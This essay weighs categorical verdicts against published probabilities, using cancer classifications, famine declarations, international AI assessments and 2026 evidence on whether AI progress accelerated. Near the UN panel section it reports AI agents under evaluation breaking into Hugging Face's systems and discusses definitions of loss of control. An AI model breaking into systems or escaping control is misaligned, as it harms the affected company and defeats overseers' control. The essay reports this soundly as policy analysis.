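In October 2015 the agency placed processed meat, such as bacon and sausages, in Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer. It estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk by about 18%. If five people in 100 would otherwise get bowel cancer in their lifetime, about six would get it after eating that much every day. Smoking, which is also in Group 1, makes lung cancer at least 15 times as likely.

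Tobacco was already in Group 1, and *The Guardian* ran a headline saying that processed meats "rank alongside smoking as cancer causes". The agency had anticipated this misreading and published answers to common questions, including estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. Three days after the announcement, WHO issued a statement explaining that the agency had not asked people to stop eating processed meat.

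Some shoppers responded, and British sales of packaged bacon and sausages in the following week were about a sixth lower than a year earlier, according to the market research firm IRI. Someone who understood the 18% figure might also buy less bacon, so the drop does not show that these shoppers misunderstood the finding.

While the agency was considering aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, a committee that advises WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on food additives was assessing the risk. The two published their results together on 14 July 2023. The agency put aspartame in Group 2B, based on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. The committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink, depending on how much aspartame each contains.

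Publishing both findings together was a good way to prevent confusion, but Reuters had reported the expected classification two weeks earlier. For those two weeks, people could read that aspartame was about to be classified as a possible carcinogen, but not what the risk assessment had found. The US Food and Drug Administration later disagreed with the classification itself, because it saw significant shortcomings in the supporting studies.

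Few studies have directly tested how people understand the groups, and the clearest one concerns mobile phones. In 2011 the agency put the phones' radio waves in Group 2B. In an online survey published in 2014, Peter Wiedemann and colleagues tested how people interpreted the agency's press release. Most misunderstood both "possibly carcinogenic" and the description of the increase in risk, and they greatly overestimated how large the risk might be. A further explanation in words reduced the misunderstandings. People probably make similar errors about meat and aspartame, although their views about food differ from their views about phones.

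### The gains and costs of a category

The main advantage of a category is that people can agree in advance on what should follow from it. California requires warnings about substances on an official list of carcinogens, and some classifications by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) automatically add a substance to that list. After IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A in 2015, the state listed it, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it unlikely to cause cancer in people. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the state could not force companies to print the warning. The automatic listing worked as the law intended, but the law had tied a consumer warning to a category that does not describe the risk to consumers.

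A famine finding has no such legal force, but it attracts attention and money. *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023) reports that many aid workers wanted a declaration in Somalia because they expected it to bring in donations. Maxwell and Hailey, who both sit on the review committee, point out in *Evidence, analysis and the politics of declaring famine* that the word also implies failures of government and of the humanitarian response. Governments resist it for that reason, and can accept a rise in malnutrition from 25 to 31% more easily than the famine finding that may come with it. In 2021 Ethiopia stopped working with the IPC after a finding it disliked, although the IPC had not classified any area there as in famine.

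Delay in declaring a famine can lead to many deaths. Somalia's famine of 2011 killed about 260,000 people, roughly half of them before the declaration in July. In 2022 the IPC found that 214,000 people in Somalia were in "Catastrophe", the name for Phase 5 for households, according to a World Peace Foundation table (2025). The IPC also projected a famine in the country that year, but it never confirmed that any area had reached all the thresholds. Aid prompted by earlier warnings may have prevented a famine, so the lack of a declaration was partly good news, but researchers later estimated that the drought caused 43,000 excess deaths that year.

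Some places can also reach a fixed threshold later in a crisis than others. L. H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues in *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (2026) that the IPC designed its death-rate threshold with rural Africa in mind, not cities in middle-income countries. Suppose that 0.4 people per 10,000 normally die each day in a poor rural district, and 0.1 in a city with a young population and good hospitals. Deaths would have to rise fivefold in the district to reach the threshold, but twentyfold in the city. Lumey and his co-authors want analysts to consider relative increases within age groups as well. This would give earlier warnings, but it requires reliable figures for normal deaths, which many poor countries lack.

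The rules on evidence can also reward obstruction. A government that keeps researchers out of an area makes it harder for the IPC to classify it, and people elsewhere may take the missing classification as a sign that conditions there are better. A probability would not depend on a minimum amount of data in the same way, so the committee could have put a high probability on famine in North Gaza while stating that the evidence was poor. The IPC's "risk of famine" statements, which warn of a plausible worst case, come closest to this, but they refer only to a "reasonable" or "realistic" chance and have no published scale. If a panel could declare AI acceleration only from the laboratories' own data, the laboratories would have a similar reason to withhold it.

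## The international AI assessments of 2024 to 2026

Two international groups of experts now assess advanced AI for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other is a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both groups describe the pace of AI progress with ordinary words such as "plausible" and "potentially", where the IPCC would choose a term from its scale.

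### From "some experts" to "plausible"

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared six months after the summit, with contributions from 75 experts. It reported that some experts thought a slowdown in progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". These different expectations were one reason researchers disagreed about the risks of AI.

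The two groups may have disagreed less than it appears. Someone who gave a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance would belong to both, because 5% is enough for "possible". Readers also could not tell whether the groups were about the same size or one had only a few people.

The first full edition appeared in January 2025, ahead of another summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. In the second, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that events had been largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in the first, but they still reported "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

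The 2026 summary calls it plausible that, by 2030, AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. The 2024 finding was about what experts believed, which anyone could check by asking them. The 2026 finding is about AI itself, but almost no outcome could contradict it, since the list covers almost every possible pace of progress.

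The same edition is much more precise about trends. AI systems succeeded in about 80% of attempts at software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the length of tasks they could complete at that rate had been doubling every seven months. If this continued, they would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. But the passage includes no estimate of how likely the trend is to continue.

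Numerical estimates can also be unclear. The edition's key points on future capabilities state that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the text that follows gives a figure of about 3,000-fold. The difference may be due to the number of years counted, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and about 3,000-fold after five, but readers have to work this out themselves.

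### Four scenarios for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives the fullest account of what "plausible" covers. It developed four scenarios and worked with Bengio's team to include them in the 2026 edition.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
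| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and learn new skills as they work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

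The last two comparisons help show what the OECD means by acceleration. Under Moore's law, computing power on a chip grew enormously, but the doubling time stayed about the same. DNA sequencing improved faster because researchers invented new methods and the doubling time shortened. By this standard, if the task length of AI systems keeps doubling every seven months, progress is continuing rather than accelerating, though many people would call the same steep curve acceleration.

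The scenarios also describe where AI will be in 2030 rather than how fast it is progressing. If progress doubled in speed for two years and then stopped, AI might end up close to the "continues" scenario even though it had accelerated. A panel that has to decide whether acceleration has begun cannot wait until 2030 to see which scenario fits.

Even a loose definition of "plausible" would limit how probable each scenario could be, because the four scenarios cover nearly every possible outcome and their probabilities should add up to about 100%. If "plausible" meant a probability of at least 10%, each scenario would have a probability between 10% and 70%. If it meant at least 1%, the range would be 1% to 97%.

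Bengio writes in his foreword that the scenarios and forecasts are meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The chapter warns them against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to technical advances with little practical effect, and recommends planning for several scenarios. This approach works well for measures that would be useful in all four scenarios, such as better testing of AI systems, but helps less with a measure that would be useful in only one. If a programme of laboratory inspections costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage only if progress accelerates, it is worth having when the probability of acceleration is above 10%, which a minister cannot determine from the word "plausible".

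The edition does give probabilities for narrower questions. For example, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. According to the UN panel, the best score had reached 88% by mid-2026 on a set of FrontierMath problems that goes up to research level.

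One bad forecast shows that the experts expected slower progress than occurred, but not that they are badly calibrated. They can learn from the error, and readers can take it into account next time. Nobody will be able to learn in this way from the statement that four scenarios were plausible.

### The forecasts of 20, 8 and 18%

The 2026 edition also reports a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The edition then states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This wording is confusing because 18% would be a decrease from the experts' initial 20%.

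METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the figures for each group:

| Median probability of acceleration | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 18% is therefore the superforecasters' figure. The condition more than doubled their estimate and brought it close to the experts' estimate, which hardly changed. The experts may already have expected AI to reach this level, or they may have thought that something else, such as computing power, would limit progress. METR gives the first explanation for a different condition, a high score on a set of day-long research tasks. Many forecasters already expected that score by 2027, so it would have given them little new information.

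A third condition, which Bengio and colleagues do not mention alongside the other two, is especially relevant to consensus declarations. METR asked forecasters to imagine that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the expert forecasters thought acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Replacing researchers is also a bigger achievement than beating them on month-long projects, so it is hard to know how much the panel's authority influenced these forecasts.

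METR measured progress by "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in computing power by the gain in algorithms' efficiency. The forecasters considered an extreme event, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

The growth rates in the 2026 edition allow a rough estimate of what this would take. Computing power for training has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. Six years at that rate would multiply it by about 11 million. Achieving the same increase in two years would require growth of about 3,400-fold a year. If computing power still grew only fivefold a year, algorithms would have to become about 675 times as efficient each year, which is almost six years of improvement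 at the current rate.

The 20% is the experts' probability that AI progress will run at triple its 2018–2024 rate for two years, so a panel should not quote it as the probability that AI progress is accelerating. They would presumably have given a higher figure for a doubling. They also made their forecasts no later than the summer of 2025, before any of the evidence from 2026 was available.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample, and just one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person can change it a good deal. If the answers were 5, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 50 and 60%, the median would be 20%, but it would rise to 25% if the person who said 15% had said 25%. Some participants also seem to have understood the question differently from others. The 2026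 edition calls the study a pilot, but its account of the forecasts omits the number of participants.

The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would lead to. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. Governments that accepted a declaration that progress had accelerated could therefore still disagree about whether drastic action was needed.

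### How the safety report reaches its wording

Government nominees only advise on the safety report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the writers then send a combined draft to the nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and the chair is ultimately responsible for the report.

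The nominees in 2024 included professors and officials, such as the British government's chief scientific adviser and a member of the European Commission's staff. The United States nominated someone from its Department of Commerce that year but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition, although American companies develop many of the leading models. The report could be published without the United States, but the American government has less reason to feel bound by the findings.

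The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It makes sense to consult these companies because they know more than anyone else about how much AI is speeding up AI research, but their strong interest in how the findings are worded is a good reason not to give them a veto.

The British government has more influence than the formal rules suggest. Its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, provides the rest. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him, and the arrangement depends on the government keeping that promise.

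In the interim report, Bengio included a page headed "Differing views". The 2026 table of contents has no such heading, though the introduction acknowledges that contributors differ on some points. An American intelligence estimate would name the agency that disagreed, which gives readers much more information than "experts disagree" because they can consider who the agency is and what it knows.

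The disclaimer is also unusual because it covers the writers, the advisers and the chair as well as the governments. The chair is responsible for the statement that dramatic acceleration is plausible, but he may privately think it very likely or very unlikely. The disclaimer makes it easier for people who disagree to work on the same document. But it also makes the result more a summary of research than a consensus declaration, since no one has to endorse any particular finding.

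The writers can work quickly because they don't need an approval session. The 2026 edition came out in February and covered research published before December 2025. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords recommending it, although neither government had approved its wording. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also complained that frameworks for managing AI risk had "limited quantitative benchmarks".

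### The UN panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. The members come from all five UN regional groups and include two Americans and two Chinese. The panel must write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and it can publish shorter briefs when it sees a need. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

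The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, so the text is best read as a first attempt.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' role at the start | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
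| Who decides the wording | The writers, led by the chair | The 40 members |
| Governments' role in the draft | Nominees comment, but cannot block it | No approval |
| Who is responsible for the text | The chair | The panel |

Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, but this does not protect the text from other interests. Staff from the UN University help with drafting and report to the panel on matters of content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund provided money or other support. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it was assessing.

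The panel and the safety report are not independent of each other either. At least five of the panel's members, including Bengio, have also worked on the safety report as writers or advisers, and the preliminary report cites the 2026 edition repeatedly. If both groups say that AI is advancing rapidly, a minister should not count this as two independent assessments.

### "Potentially accelerating"

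The preliminary report describes the pace of progress in three ways:

- The summary refers to "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress".
- The opening chapter says that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities".
- The chapter on AI science says that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating".

The first states acceleration as a fact but limits it to some areas, the second states it as a fact without that limit, and the third presents it only as a possibility. All three concern much the same evidence, including two measures on which progress had recently sped up. A government quoting the UN could choose between a strong statement in the opening chapter and a weak one in the chapter on AI science.

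"Potentially" is hard to interpret in a sentence about the present. The panel may have doubted that the measurements were accurate, or accepted them but doubted that they represented AI progress as a whole. Some members may also have believed that progress was accelerating while others did not. More data would help with the first doubt and better tests with the second, but readers cannot tell which is needed.

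The panel notes elsewhere that AI reportedly writes 75% of AI developers' new code, and that "some forecasters" expect the resulting feedback loop to accelerate progress, but it does not claim that this loop caused the measured speed-up. The phrase "some forecasters" has the same weakness as "some experts" in 2024, because it could mean most of them or only a few.

The two groups also interpret the same evidence differently. Both cite a test in which AI systems outperformed human researchers on two-hour tasks but did less well on eight-hour tasks. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on automated research "mixed" and added that the test omits real difficulties, such as unclear goals and slow experiments. The UN panel pointed out that AI had improved since the test and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both points are fair, but the first text would leave readers less worried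 about acceleration than the second.

The panel goes further than the safety report in describing the future. It says the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", but gives no date or probability. Its list of possible trajectories runs from early AI agents to "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. The panel mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but, unlike the OECD, does not describe a future in which progress stalls.

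### Broad agreement among 40 members

The panel describes its text as a "broad consensus". No member has to endorse every point, and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, which predates the panel, used almost the same wording for what it called a "majority consensus".

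Broad agreement with a whole report is weak evidence of agreement with any one sentence in it. If a report contains 100 findings and each of the panel's 40 members rejects one, every member agrees with 99% of the text. Each finding has the support of at least 39 members if they all reject different ones, but if they all reject the same finding, the report contains one that every member rejects. The real numbers are surely less extreme, but the panel does not say how many members accepted the statement about acceleration.

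This is a pity, because the panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The panel could report, without naming anyone, that 31 members, for example, thought progress was accelerating, five did not and four were undecided. But its rule does prevent a single member from forcing the others to weaken a sentence, which probably helped 40 people from different fields finish a report within months.

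### Undefined words

The UN panel's preliminary report defines no scale of likelihood or confidence and does not explain why. The 2026 safety report defines none in its account of scope and methods, its executive summary or its section on capabilities up to 2030.

Both still use probability words. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a forecast that could be wrong. They also write that measures to manage the risks "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is practically certain, since they describe incidents that have already happened. A reader who inferred the meaning of "likely" from the second sentence would think the first was practically certain too.

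The UN panel published its summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, which gives it another reason to define its terms. The experiments on the IPCC's terms found that printing numbers beside the words reduces differences in meaning between languages, but the panel has no numbers for "potentially".

There are also reasonable arguments against a scale. In 2024 Bengio's team described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science", and in 2026 it found that researchers could not reliably predict when AI would gain particular abilities. Under those conditions, a word with a defined probability might make a guess look like a measurement. The UN panel also had only about three months, and its members would have needed some of that time to agree on definitions and learn to use them consistently.

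Under the IPCC's rules, a finding on dramatic acceleration by 2030 might have carried only ratings of evidence and agreement, with no probability, because the evidence was arguably limited and the agreement was certainly low. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would still have been better than "plausible", because it makes clear that knowledge is lacking without suggesting that acceleration is improbable.

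The UN panel included experts' numerical forecasts when someone had already collected them. For example, it cites a large survey in which economists' median forecast for American productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9 and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The panel could have surveyed its own 40 members about acceleration in the same way, which would have given it five times as many experts as METR's pilot study.

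### Reactions and the next report

When the panel published its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait." UN News (2026) also quotes him saying "we can no longer say we did not know". Neither remark depends on whether progress is accelerating.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports Bengio's comment that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. This comment also does not imply that AI progress is accelerating, because the gap will grow if AI improves at a steady rate and governments adapt more slowly. This may be why the panel could warn urgently while remaining vague about acceleration.

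According to Mila, the co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline of evidence that all governments could use. A few days later, governments discussed AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel did not need their approval to publish the report.

The panel issued its first brief on 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel released the brief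 as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders could read it within months of the incident.

In discussing the incident in the press release, the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The IPCC failed to distinguish uncertainty from evidence of safety in its 1995 finding on Antarctic ice.

However, the brief defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report does. The safety report uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, and it concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The UN panel's brief uses it for situations in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, which is a much easier condition to meet. Someone who read both might think the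 danger had grown more between February and September than it had. The incident was real evidence, but part of the apparent increase comes from the broader definition.

According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel plans a fuller report for 2027. That report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. The panel has listed possible subjects for further briefs, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI regulation. AI acceleration is not on the list, but the panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could ask it for a finding on it.

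## Declaring AI acceleration: a probability or a category

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had published a technical account of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

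Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But investors could not tell from the word "met" whether Anthropic was 55% or 95% sure. A panel making the same judgment for governments would have evidence from several companies, and that evidence conflicts.

### Whether progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and to three other measures. Three of the four measures had sped up, and the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all others. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and their line was two to three times as steep as the other. Several other curves fitted each measure nearly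 as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress would count as accelerating only if the doubling time shortened, but the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models, which raised the growth rate from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

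The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept METR's tasks but allowed for errors in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A series of models that improved steadily could move through the easier range quickly and seem to accelerate.

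The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use it as a shared safety measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text, and the loss is its logarithm. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. The new rate is about seven times the old one, but the ratio depends on how one fits the trend lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

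It does not follow that AI is progressing seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If loss did not reflect those gains, it is a poor baseline for the present ones. OpenAI also measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

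On 5 December three METR researchers tried to explain why the break in OpenAI's loss appears in neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own. They tentatively suggested, Techkoll reports, that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model with a weaker base can compensate by reasoning well at length, so test scores can follow a steady trend while the source of the gains changes. Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published the day before, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

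METR's examination of Anthropic used the company's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team thought "about twice" was right but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

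Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at its old pace. With public models alone, one could still argue that this is what happened.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

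| Measure | Change in pace | From |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, all companies | 2–3 times, for reasoning models | 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of that index | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7 times (4–10) | February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's and METR's indices | No break to match OpenAI's loss | Early 2026 |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | – |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | None reported | – |

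A panel could be fairly sure that AI has improved faster since 2024 at tasks with checkable answers. It would have much less evidence for a second, industry-wide speed-up in 2026, and it could say little about open-ended work. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

The answer also depends on the baseline, so a company could meet one test and fail another in the same month. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was working about twice as fast as "a year ago". Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

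### Whether AI is the cause

METR's 80% figure for AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up was a subjective estimate. Brinsa reports that the team confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, and thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, so even a panel with full access might not have agreed.

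*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread that began that year, offers a rival explanation for METR's findings that does not depend on help from AI. It considers each laboratory separately. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Neither company has clearly sped up twice. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

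In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a similar alternative explanation for OpenAI's falling loss, arguing that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. Anthropic had also said that the gains it could identify behind the jump that came with Mythos were from human research, though it could not publish the details.

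If companies are using up a backlog, their progress should fall back to the old pace once they have caught up, whereas if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace should hold or keep rising, and at more than one company. The industry-wide indices show no break in early 2026, which fits the backlog explanation slightly better, but the best evidence for AI-driven acceleration may be in the material METR could not publish. A panel without access to that material would have to rely on METR's account of it.

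Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The policy requires only that AI be a "plausible" cause, so someone who gave nostalgebraist's explanation a 60% chance could still agree that the threshold had been met.

Google DeepMind's statements about AI acceleration are hard to reconcile. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports a November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. A month earlier, the company had said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI could be a major factor in progress that has not sped up, or something may have changed between the two statements. More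 frequent releases also don't necessarily mean that the models are improving faster.

### The same judgement in four forms

Suppose that, after weighing all this, a panel puts the probability that progress has sped up at 80%, and the probability that AI is the main cause, if progress has sped up, at 60%. Its members have agreed to make a categorical finding only when the probability is above 75%. The sentences below and their figures are invented for illustration.

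| Form | Faster progress | AI as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "AI progress has accelerated." | "The panel has not established that AI is the main cause." |
| Likelihood term (IPCC scale) | "AI progress has likely accelerated." | "If so, AI research by AI is more likely than not the main cause." |
| Confidence statement | "AI progress has accelerated (medium confidence)." | "AI is the main cause (limited evidence, low agreement)." |
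| Number, date and test | "There is an 80% probability that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting unreleased models, rose at least 1.5 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. Auditors will publish the scores by December 2027." | "If it did, there is a 60% probability that AI accounts for more than half of the increase. Laboratories will test this by December 2027 by assigning research projects at random to the newest models or to year-old ones." |

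The panel thinks each claim is probably true, but the categories make the two look like opposites by listing one as established and the other as not established. With a threshold of 85%, the panel would have found neither established. For the cause, the confidence statement gives only the two ratings, as the IPCC's rules require when evidence is this weak and disputed. Of the four, this statement reflects the state of the research most accurately, but it is also the least useful to a minister who has to make a decision.

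Probability words also cannot be multiplied the way numbers can. A treaty might apply only if progress has sped up and AI is the main cause. If the probability that progress has sped up is 80%, and the probability that AI is the main cause if it has is 60%, the probability of both is 48%. A reader told only that the first is "likely" and the second "more likely than not" would probably not realize that the combination is slightly less likely than not.

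The test for the cause is weaker than the one for the pace. A trial could show that projects with the newest models finish in half the time, but a laboratory's overall progress also depends on computing power and on which projects its managers choose. The panel would still have to work out how much of the overall speed-up came from the models. But to write the test, members must say what would change their minds, which none of the other forms requires. METR's 2025 pilot study gave its forecasters conditions of this kind.

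### Scientists' value judgements

The case for publishing a probability goes back to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make moral judgements as part of their work. He reasoned that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a scientist should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

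Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should give the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. Whether a vaccine is free of live polio virus matters much more if it is for children than if it is for animals, so a scientist who simply accepts that it is safe cannot have set the right standard for both. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that to state that a probability is 80% is to accept another hypothesis, that 80% is correct. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it.

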